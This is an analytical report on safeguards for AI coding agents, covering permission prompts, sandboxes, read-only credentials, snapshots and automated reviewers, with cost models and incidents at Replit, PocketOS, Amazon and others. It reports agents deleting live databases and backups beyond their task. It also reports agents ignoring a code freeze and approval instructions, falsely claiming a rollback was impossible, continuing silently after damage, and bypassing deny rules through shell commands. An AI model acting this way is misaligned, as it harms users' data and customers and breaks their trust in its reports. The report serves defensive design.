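A prompt may fail here for the same reason. A user who thinks she is in the test environment expects to see deletions, so she has no reason to question one. If the prompt names the storage volume by a string of letters and digits, she would have to look it up. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that vendors show in permission prompts whether an action can be undone. A prompt that read "no backup outside this volume" would at least warn a user who thought she was deleting a test copy. But the harness could show this only if it had that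 information, and its information about the resource could also be wrong.

The more reliable test is to try something that should fail, such as opening the live database with the agent's credential. If the attempt fails, nobody has to recognise the database as live. If it succeeds, the user learns before the agent deletes anything that the environment isn't closed off.

### Should users be strict everywhere?

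These cases support a serious objection to skipping prompts for throwaway work, because both users and agents misjudge what is disposable. A user who reads every prompt doesn't have to make that judgment. The habit protects her when a copy she thought was disposable isn't, and otherwise she loses only a few seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow choices widen what the agent may do without the user noticing, and that a sandbox protects users only if somebody has configured it correctly.

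A mistake costs far more than a prompt, but forty unnecessary prompts still cost $20 an afternoon. If a mistake costs $20,000 and d is 0.136, the prompts pay for themselves only if at least one such afternoon in 136 includes a harmful action on live data that the user believed was disposable. If d is 0.05, the rate must be at least one in 50. A team with badly labelled databases might come close to that, but it seems high for most users.

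The main reply is that needless prompts weaken the habit the objection relies on. Users pay less attention as harmless prompts accumulate, and some turn prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given them enough information to decide, with some reports in both groups. Users accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how common this is, since people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong. They do show that a strict setting may lead users to turn prompts off instead of reading them all.

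We can compare the two policies by the harmful actions they catch. Let s be the share of harmful actions that happen in settings the user wrongly believes to be throwaway. Prompting everywhere gives her some chance to catch all harmful actions, but at a lower hit rate, d₁. Prompting only in settings she recognises as real gives a higher hit rate, d₂, but misses the share s entirely. Prompting everywhere catches more if

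s > 1 − d₁/d₂

With the rates from Anthropic's testers, 17% early and 5% late, s would have to exceed 71%. If idle prompts lowered the hit rate only as much as three weeks of identical warnings did in the phone experiment, from 87% to 55%, the threshold would be 37%. If idle prompts didn't lower attention at all, prompting everywhere would catch more harmful actions at any s above zero, but would still take up users' time.

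Nobody seems to have published an estimate of s. A company could get one by occasionally asking developers which database their agent is connected to and checking their answers against the actual connection. It could then count how many harmful actions happened in the sessions they had misjudged. To measure the effect on attention, it could randomly assign developers to get prompts everywhere or only outside verified throwaway settings. After several weeks, it could plant a dangerous command among the prompts on real data in both groups, as Anthropic did with its testers. It should count developers who had switched their prompts off as missing the command, since they wouldn't have seen it. If the group with prompts everywhere caught the command as often as the other group, the objection would be much stronger.

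Until somebody runs that trial, users can address much of the objection by strictly checking the setting rather than each action. One check takes about as much effort as answering a few prompts, and it targets the mistake behind the objection. The user has to repeat the check when the setting changes, for example when she adds a credential or leaves unsaved work in the folder.

### Checking a setting before turning prompts off

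Anthropic advises users who run Claude Code in their own containers to review which folders it can write to, which credentials it can reach and which network connections it can make. A full check also has to cover confidentiality, reliance and cost:

1. Imagine that the agent deletes everything it can write to. If somebody would have to redo work, save that work elsewhere first.
2. Search the folder for personal data, passwords and `.env` files, including files that a tool copied in automatically.
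3. Try an action that should fail, such as a login to the live database or a push to the shared repository.
4. Set a spending limit if any action can cost money, including a read, and use a local copy for bulk queries.
5. Confirm the address of the database or server from the connection itself, not from its name or the agent's description.
6. Decide who will check the result before anybody uses it.
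7. Remove any "don't ask again" rules when the work is finished, because they may apply elsewhere.

If a check fails and the user can't fix the problem, she should keep prompts for the actions the problem affects. For example, if the agent can push from a clone, she needs a prompt before a push but not before a test run.

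## What a mistake on real data costs to repair

The $20,000 loss in case B combines several costs, and most of them grow the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

### The parts of the loss

| Part | Example in case B |
|---|---|
| Time until someone notices | A customer asks about a missing order two weeks later |
| Time to restore | A developer finds the right backup and loads it |
| Data written since the backup | Last night's copy lacks this morning's orders |
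| Downtime | The shop closes its website during the repair |
| Work built on the error | The manager buys stock based on a sales report with orders missing |
| Duties to the people affected | The shop has to inform customers, and perhaps a regulator |
| What nobody can restore | A customer has gone to another shop for good |

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the harder almost every part of the repair becomes. The website keeps adding orders to the damaged database, and staff keep making decisions based on it. Old backups also expire. According to Railway's *Backups*, for example, the hosting company keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. A customer with only daily copies who finds a mistake after two weeks has no copy from before it. If she also has weekly copies, she can use one, but it may be up to seven days older than the mistake.

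A company's legal duties after a mistake depend on what the data is about. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach, just as a leak does. The company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Case B after an hour and after two weeks

Suppose the agent's command deletes 300 customer rows at 10 a.m. Of these, 60 belong to people who merely share an e-mail address with somebody else. The database also deletes the orders attached to each row. The shop backs up its database at 2 a.m., takes one order an hour around the clock, and earns $40 on each. Staff time costs $90 an hour. All these figures are assumptions.

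If the manager spends five minutes reading the matching rows before the command runs, she sees the problem and refuses. That costs $7.50.

If she notices at 11 a.m., the shop closes its website. Working out what happened takes an hour, and restoring last night's backup takes another. The backup lacks the nine orders that arrived after 2 a.m., so somebody re-enters them from the confirmation e-mails at three minutes each. The shop also loses two orders while the website is closed.

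After two weeks, restoring the whole database would erase the 336 orders placed since the deletion. If the newest usable backup is a weekly one, it could also erase up to a week of earlier orders. Re-entering as many as 504 orders would cost $2,268, and the shop would still lose address changes and refunds. It would be better to load the old backup beside the live database and compare the 300 deleted rows with it, which takes five minutes per row. Tracing the fault, loading the backup and correcting the reports each take a day.

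By then, 20 customers have been waiting for orders that no longer exist. Each customer costs the shop $150 for a refund and a replacement, plus $500 in lost future profit if they never come back. Writing to each of the 60 people takes ten minutes, and legal advice costs $1,500.

| | Stopped before it runs | Found after an hour | Found after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the command or tracing the fault | $7.50 | $90 | $720 |
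| Restoring the data | – | $90 | $2,970 |
| Re-entering newer orders | – | $40.50 | – |
| Closed website | – | $80 | – |
| Correcting reports and stock orders | – | – | $720 |
| Refunds and replacements | – | – | $3,000 |
| Lost customers | – | – | $10,000 |
| Informing people and legal advice | – | – | $2,400 |
| Total | $7.50 | $300.50 | $19,810 |

Finding the mistake after an hour costs 40 times as much as stopping it, and finding it after two weeks costs 66 times as much as finding it after an hour. Half of the two-week total is a guess about lost customers, but even without that half, the two-week repair would cost more than thirty times as much as the one-hour repair.

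The $20,000 used for L so far is therefore the cost of a mistake discovered late. If the manager could count on noticing the mistake within an hour, L would be about $300, and a twenty-second glance at the prompt would be worth its cost only if p were above 1 in 82.

She can't count on it, though. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the file-damage reports that allow a judgment, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. If 83% of mistakes like this one cost $300 and the rest cost $19,810, the average is about $3,600, and late discoveries account for 93% of it. The true average may be higher, since a missing customer row is harder to spot than a missing folder. The agent probably won't alert her either, since in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

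A fence is a limit that the system enforces without asking anyone. The main argument for having one in place before the agent's first write is that a prompt and early discovery both depend on the same person paying attention. A manager who misses the problem in a command when approving it may also miss the damage to the customer table an hour later.

A read-only login stops the agent from changing data even if the manager doesn't notice a problem. The agent can still list the duplicates, and the manager can delete the ones she has checked. She may still make a mistake, but she will be looking at a list of customers instead of a line of code. If the login takes ten minutes to set up, it costs $15. With an average loss of $3,600, that is worth paying if the chance of a harmful write is above 1 in 240. The login also covers every later write in the session at no extra cost. Adding it after a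 wrong deletion prevents further damage but doesn't restore any rows.

Prisma, which makes database tools, has come to a similar view of its own prompts. One used to warn that a reset would erase all data, then accept a single `y` as confirmation. When the tool detects an agent, it now refuses to run the most destructive commands until a human explicitly consents. Prisma argues that even this isn't enough and that the system should make it impossible to start a catastrophic action. It is also promoting a new version built on that idea.

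### Leaks, and backups the agent can delete

A backup can restore data that an agent has deleted or changed, but it can't undo a leak, because someone else still has a copy. Replacing a leaked password stops further use of it, but doesn't reverse what an attacker has already done or copied. A customer can't replace her leaked order history, and she would have to move house to change a leaked home address.

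In case B, the snapshot made a quick glance at the prompt unnecessary, but it gives no reason to skip a prompt before the agent sends customer data somewhere, because L is the same with or without the snapshot. Leaks are also easy to miss, because nothing disappears. The cases in which users never noticed the harm typically involved silent credential theft, and security researchers reported them.

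A backup also gives little protection if the agent's credential can delete or overwrite it. Suppose the manager's snapshot is in the same hosting account as the database, and the agent's login has full rights there. The snapshot protects her if the agent deletes the wrong rows, but not if it deletes the storage that holds both the database and the snapshot. If one harmful action in ten does that, the average loss is $2,180 rather than the $200 she expected. The copies would also tend to disappear when she needs them most, because an agent that decides to start afresh has a reason to delete the old copies along with the database.

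### Four incidents

The following table compares four incidents from 2025 and 2026.

| Incident | Loss | Recovery | Permission prompt | Fence that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database with more than 2,400 records | Successful, by rollback | No account mentions one | Separate databases for development and live use |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | A user's home folder, including stored passwords | None reported | Unknown | A sandbox limited to the project |
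| Kiro at Amazon, December 2025 | Up to 13 hours of one service in one region | Service resumed | Unknown, though Kiro asks by default | A role without the right to delete the environment |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and access to its backups | Apparently complete, after about three days | None from the hosting service; unknown for the coding tool | A token without the right to delete storage |

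PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login error in the test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains but that could also delete volumes. One nine-second request deleted the database and, as far as Crane could see, every backup from the previous three months.

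On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. He expected the billing to take weeks to sort out, and he contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. So PocketOS mostly lost time and goodwill, although its customers went a weekend without their records.

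The recovery was far from certain. The request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps offsite copies for disasters such as a data-centre failure. But another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Crane's post spread widely, which may have helped him get a better answer.

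Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. The programming interface, which the agent used, had neither this delay nor a confirmation step, though Railway has since added the delay. It is unclear from the accounts whether Cursor asked for approval, and a user who believed the agent was working on a test copy might have approved anyway. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if nobody recognised the volume. Crane complains that Railway offered no such tokens. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice clear.

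PocketOS also had written rules for the agent, including a ban on destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which isn't a Git command, but anybody who understood the rule's purpose would have stopped. According to Information Age, the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it's correct.

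The damage at Replit was easier to repair than the agent claimed. According to SaaStr, the deleted database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that it had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding data he could restore in minutes. After a mistake, users should look up the recovery options themselves.

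SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze, while The Register reports them next to a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 invented people. Either way, the freeze failed. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that the agent had violated it again seconds after he complained that nobody could enforce a freeze.

A clearly worded prompt would probably have stopped the deletion at Replit, because a user who has just frozen all changes has good reason to refuse one. According to Fortune (2025), the agent reported that it had ignored an instruction not to proceed without human approval. But the development version and the live product shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realised, so a prompt that mentioned only "the database" might have misled the user. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the two would be separated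 automatically. With separate databases, the agent could have wiped the development data without touching the live records.

There is much less evidence on the deleted home folder. @IT repeats the account from a series of incident reports by the software company Docker. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old code repository, and the agent ran a command that deleted the whole home folder. The user couldn't recover the data, which included the keychain where a Mac stores passwords. @IT doesn't mention whether the user approved the command or had a backup.

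A reader could easily miss such a command, because a single character, `~`, stands for the home folder in the shell. In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the home folder instead. A sandbox that limited changes to the repository would have stopped both commands.

Amazon disputes the usual account of the Kiro incident. According to a Reuters story carried by WIXX, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says it received no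 customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

Both accounts of the cause can be true, since an agent can be given too broad a role and then make a bad decision with it. Amazon's statement doesn't address what Kiro decided to do, and Amazon has an interest in blaming the access rights because it sells Kiro. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Amazon told TechRadar, in *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users choose which actions it can take. This doesn't establish whether an engineer approved this action, had switched the prompts off, or never saw one. Under either account, a narrower role would have prevented the outage. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

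### What 290 reports add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers public reports about 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issue pages. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. An AI agent labelled most of the reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels by hand.

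Among the incidents and attacks with a clear outcome, recovery was easy in 31%, for example with one Git command, and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, users lost data permanently, with everything lost in 23% of cases and only part of it, such as work not yet committed to Git, in 17%. Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%, so a backup of the project alone wouldn't have been enough.

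In the 80 reports involving automatic approval, a prompt would have given users a chance to refuse, but most might not have refused. If they had caught harmful actions at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80. At the 60% rate in Yan's study, prompts would have stopped about 48.

The researchers use a Codex prompt to illustrate the problem behind the 31 reports of uninformative prompts. A user had asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed a shell script with an error check, an editing command and a search, and offered to stop asking about that type of editing command. The edit was harmless, but accepting the offer could have allowed later edits to much more important files.

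Unfollowed instructions contributed to 56 reports. In 38 of them, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's context when it shortened a long conversation. Some reports involved both problems. A model that follows instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has. The harness may drop an instruction such as "don't touch the live database" within hours without notifying the user.

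None of this evidence gives a value for p, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Suppose people ran 100 million agent sessions in the period covered. If they reported every case of confirmed harm, the 158 cases would mean a rate of about one in 630,000 sessions. If they reported only one case in a thousand, the rate would be about one in 630. The break-even probability in case B, 1 in 5,400 at d = 0.136, lies between these rates. Even a correct count would give an average over all kinds of work, most of which never touches a live database.

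The reports are more useful for estimating L, but they probably overstate a typical loss. Few people publicly report an overwritten scratch file, and news outlets pick the most dramatic cases, such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The 40% rate of permanent loss therefore applies only to reported cases, and the rate among all harmful actions could be much lower. But public reports also miss mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, which cause the largest losses in case B.

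## Limits and undo in place of questions

A read-only login protects the customer table in case B even if the manager misses a problem, and a snapshot lets her repair the damage afterwards. Neither asks her a question when the agent acts. They change different terms of the formula:

| Safeguard | When the agent tries something harmful | Term it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone decides each time | d | c and h for every prompt |
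| Fence | The system refuses without asking | p, because fewer harmful actions can run | Setting it up, and any legitimate work it blocks |
| Undo | The action runs, and someone can reverse it | L | Keeping copies, and the time to restore them |

The effects of fences and snapshots multiply. Suppose a fence blocks nine in ten harmful actions, and a snapshot reduces the loss per remaining action from $20,000 to $2,000. Together they cut the expected loss by 99% without a prompt. At d = 0.136, a twenty-second prompt is then worth its cost only if p, before the fence, is above 1 in 54. Without the fence and snapshot, the threshold is 1 in 5,400.

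A fence works as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first. Undo still depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time.

### How a sandbox limits a command

Suppose the agent runs `npm test` in a project where one of the installed packages contains malicious code. A prompt would show only a routine command. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens if the command runs in Claude Code's sandbox instead:

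1. Claude Code starts the command inside a boundary enforced by the operating system, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. Every program the command starts is inside the boundary too.
2. When one of these programs opens a file, the operating system checks the path. By default, the program can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Other writes fail with an error.
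3. The programs have no direct route to the network. They have to go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which compares the name of each destination with a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty.
4. If the destination isn't on the list, the command waits for a decision, which in Manual mode comes from the user. A "yes" lasts for the session unless she makes it permanent.
5. The model receives the output, including any errors. If the sandbox blocked something the task needs, the model can ask to rerun the command outside it. In Manual mode, the user then sees a prompt with the title "Bash command (unsandboxed)".

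An ordinary test run needs no prompt. A malicious package triggers one only if it tries to contact an unfamiliar server, and the user learns more from a prompt about that server than from a prompt about `npm test`.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, the package could upload the user's login keys, and without the file limit, it could change a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program to reach the network. Claude Code also blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings files, even in the working folder, because a command could otherwise grant itself more permissions.

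Codex also asks before going outside its sandbox, but its defaults are stricter than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI, the sandbox is on by default, network access is off, and the folder that holds Git's history is read-only. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on and can choose whether sandboxed commands still prompt. A user who turns those prompts off can still require them for particular commands, such as `git push`.

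Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The file editor and the connectors to other services run outside it and follow the permission rules. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder and seeing whether the attempt fails.

Companies can set these limits for all their staff. OpenAI (2026) says its administrators require a sandbox, allow a few expected domains, block the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

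### The 84% figure

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that in the company's internal use, sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%". It doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this, or how many people and what kinds of work the figure covers.

The figure covers only the number of prompts, not how many harmful actions the sandbox blocked, whether people read the remaining 16% of prompts more carefully, or how much time they saved. Anthropic gives no evidence to support its use of the word "safely".

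Fewer prompts could still improve attention. If a user saw ten prompts in a session instead of 60, the decline found in the phone experiment would leave her hit rate at about 13% by the end, rather than 4%. This assumes that repetition causes the decline and has the same effect with agent prompts.

The reduction also depends on how often the work crosses the boundary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested agents on 112 small file tasks and counted how often a user had to step in. On tasks inside the project folder, Codex needed no approvals, while Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, needed 0.8 per task. On tasks that reached outside the folder, Codex needed 0.8 per task, only about a quarter fewer than Claude Code's 1.1. The two products also use different models and rules, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's 84% reduction may largely reflect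 how seldom its engineers' agents need to leave the project folder.

### Credentials and deny rules

Claude Code's sandbox does little for cases A and B. Most database clients don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an allowed host. On Linux, they can't reach a database server on the user's own machine either. The user would have to run `psql` outside the sandbox, where it has her full access, so the limits have to be set in the database.

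The database server checks every statement, so it rejects a `DELETE` from a read-only account, even one hidden in a script. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create an account for the agent and grant it only the `SELECT` (read) privilege on the tables the task needs. A setting that makes sessions read-only by default is weaker, because the agent can turn it off.

The analyst in case A could store the weather data in a file-based database such as SQLite inside the project folder, so that her queries can run in the sandbox. This is simpler than combining a read-only account with an allow rule for `psql`. Because `psql` can also run shell commands, that rule would allow much more than queries.

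A scoped credential permits only certain operations on certain resources. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent's Git program has a credential that works only with a dedicated proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that the push goes to the configured branch, attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub. An attacker can't trick the agent into revealing the real token, because the token never enters the sandbox. Claude Code can do something similar on the user's machine. Commands receive a placeholder instead of a password, and a proxy substitutes the real password only in requests to allowed hosts.

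A credential can also be short-lived. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. A token that expires after an hour would be useless to an agent that finds it in a file the next day. Expiry wouldn't help against an agent that already holds a valid token, since a deletion like the one at PocketOS takes seconds.

Deny rules are the weakest of these limits because the harness compares the text of a command with a pattern. A rule against `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, filters that missed a command's real effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. In 77, shell commands bypassed the rules for the agent's built-in tools, for example when an agent used `cat` to read a file it wasn't allowed to open. A deny rule can still catch an accidental command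 written in its usual form. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file also applies to sandboxed commands, so `cat` can't open that file while the sandbox is on.

### Trying a change before keeping it

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps together or discards together. The agent in case B could use one to show the manager what its deletion would do:

```
BEGIN;
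DELETE FROM customers a USING customers b
  WHERE a.email = b.email AND a.id < b.id
  RETURNING a.id, a.name, a.email;
ROLLBACK;
```

`RETURNING` lists the deleted rows, and `ROLLBACK` restores them. The manager can now look through 300 names and may notice that some are married couples. The list doesn't include the orders that the database deletes along with each customer, so the agent should count those too.

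The agent should roll back at once instead of waiting for the manager's answer, because the affected rows stay locked until it does, and the website can't update them. The agent also needs permission to delete, so running `COMMIT` instead of `ROLLBACK` would make the deletion permanent. It's therefore safer for the agent to do the trial on a copy and let the manager run the final version herself.

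*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a comparable arrangement for files. Its file system, YoloFS, sits on top of the user's existing one and has three parts:

- Staging keeps the agent's changes separate. The agent sees its own edits, but the original files don't change until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself.
- Snapshots record the state after each command. YoloFS lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier state.
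- Permission requests cover access that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret. The user sees the name of the file, for example "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", instead of the command.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

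In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but treated them as normal. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent interpreted as part of deployment. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them. But no people took part in the test, so we don't know how many would have noticed the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to spot than it would be among hundreds of changed files.

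On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. YoloFS added little delay. In a test with the Linux source code, accepting more than 100,000 changed files took 3.5 seconds. YoloFS runs only on Linux and can't reverse changes to a database on another machine.

### Choosing between permission and a prompt

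The idea of reserving questions for actions that are hard to reverse is older than coding agents. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How To Ask For Permission*, proposed guidelines for phones and other platforms that run apps from many developers. They treated attention as a limited resource and wanted to interrupt users only when no better method was available. A designer goes through five questions in order, and the first "yes" decides the method:

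| Question | If yes | Case A: a query | Case B: the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? | Allow it automatically | Yes, nothing changes | No |
| If an app abuses it, is it merely annoying? | Allow it automatically | – | No |
| Did the user start the request? | Build the approval into the task | – | Only in part, since she asked for a clean-up but didn't choose the rows |
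| Can the user alter the action? | Build the approval into the task | – | Yes, she can choose which rows to delete |
| Must it work without her immediate approval? | Ask in advance | – | – |

If every answer is "no", the platform shows a prompt.

A photo chooser can build approval into the task, so that selecting a picture also gives the app permission to read it. For case B, the guidelines suggest a list of suspected duplicates with a checkbox beside each pair, rather than a yes/no prompt. Checking the boxes would be part of the job the manager wanted done, and the list would give her the information to do it.

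If the agent had to delete rows overnight, she would need to give permission in advance. That may not save her the decision, since most people in Yan's study who could set standing rules chose "ask".

Felt and colleagues applied the guidelines to 83 smartphone permissions. They concluded that phones could allow 55% automatically and build approval for 23% into the task itself. Another 16% needed a prompt, and 6% needed approval when the user installed the app. They also wanted a record of automatic permissions, such as a note showing which app last changed the wallpaper, with a button to undo the change. In a preliminary evaluation of 20 popular iPhone apps, they estimated an average of 0.25 prompts per app, but they didn't test whether people would read them.

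The guidelines are harder to apply to agents. A phone designer can classify "change the wallpaper" once, but a harness needs information about what a `psql` command can reach before it can classify it. A sandbox or a read-only account provides some of that information by ruling out certain effects regardless of the command.

### What fences cost and where they fail

Setting up a sandbox takes time, especially on Linux, where the user may have to install packages and change a security setting. If setup takes half an hour, it costs $45. If the sandbox then cut a user's 60 daily prompts by 84%, it would save about $25 a day and pay for itself in two days, even if it never blocked a harmful action. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles, which Codex users can set up to combine file and network rules.

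Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. In 41 of the 290 reports, a poorly fitting sandbox was part of the problem. Some of these sandboxes blocked tests or builds, and others left important files exposed. After a failure, the harness often offers to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, and Codex then asked to run them outside it, using prompts that showed the commands but not the damage they would do.

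An old allow rule can remove even that prompt. In Claude Code, a rule that matches a command also approves running it outside the sandbox. Many users have a rule such as `python:*`, which lets a Python script that fails inside the sandbox run again with full access and no prompt. Users can prevent this by turning off reruns outside the sandbox. Permanent exceptions are also risky if they cover a script in the working folder, because the agent can edit the script and then run it without any limits.

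Data can still leak through permitted network connections. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files with passwords and login keys. The sandbox's proxy normally checks the name of the destination but not the content of encrypted traffic. If the user allows github.com, a malicious program could upload her files to an attacker's repository there. Allowing only a few destinations helps, but it's safer if the agent can't read the secrets at all.

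Snapshots can't reverse effects outside the system they cover. Restoring the shop's database doesn't recall an e-mail or cancel a payment. Transactions have the same limit. If a deletion makes another program send customers a message, `ROLLBACK` restores the rows but doesn't unsend the message.

### When a prompt still helps

A prompt is still useful when the task requires the action, a mistake would do serious harm despite undo, and the user knows something the system doesn't. If the task doesn't need the action, a limit can block it. If undo keeps the harm small, reviewing the result afterwards usually takes less effort than answering a prompt each time. If the user knows no more than the system, her answer is a guess.

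The analyst's task in case A requires her queries, but a mistake would cost only about ten cents to repair, so a prompt adds nothing. The deletion in case B meets all three conditions. The shop already has backups, but the average loss from a mistake is still about $3,600 because some mistakes are discovered late. If the manager spends five minutes on a clear list and catches 80% of mistakes, her review is worth the $7.50 it costs when p is above 1 in 384, and the chance that this command deletes the wrong people is much higher.

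Prompts are also useful for messages to other people. Suppose the agent has written an e-mail to all the shop's customers, and a serious error would cost $1,000. Restoring a snapshot won't recall the e-mail, and a fence that blocked it would prevent the task. People can also judge a message more easily than a shell command. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action refused an unrequested public post 79% of the time. If users caught errors in e-mails at that rate, a twenty-second check would be worthwhile if more than about one e-mail in 1,600 contained a $1,000 error.

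Prompts are harder to justify when an agent tries to reach something outside its sandbox. A developer's answer is useful if she knows that her project downloads packages from the server in question. If she doesn't recognise the address, blocking it is safer than asking her, and both Claude Code and Codex can be set to block unlisted addresses without a prompt. She can add the address to the list later if the task needs it.

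## Automated reviewers in place of the user

A fence can block only what somebody ruled out in advance. Whether a deletion is harmful often depends on what the user asked for, and Anthropic and OpenAI now each offer a second model that judges this in the user's place. A review costs a few cents at most and takes none of the user's attention, so c is small and h is zero. The reviewer's value then depends mainly on how many harmful actions it blocks (d) and how many harmless ones (f).

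### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes the path an action takes through Claude Code's auto mode:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. It ignores allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as `python:*`, until the user leaves auto mode.
2. File reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything run without review. So do edits to files inside the project.
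3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast check answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs.
4. If the fast check flags the action, a slower check reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the slower check blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
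6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

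The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, since a persuasive one could sway the decision. It also removes tool output, where planted instructions usually arrive. A separate filter scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the output, the reviewer lacks some facts. If an agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from the queue or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some additional context, such as whether a folder contains uncommitted work that a Git command would discard.

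More than twenty default rules list what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending data outside and weakening security. The reviewer treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion. By default, according to Anthropic, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the servers configured for its repository, so a company has to list its other systems or accept blocks on routine work.

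### What auto mode gets wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed, in 52 cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed, in 1,000 cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

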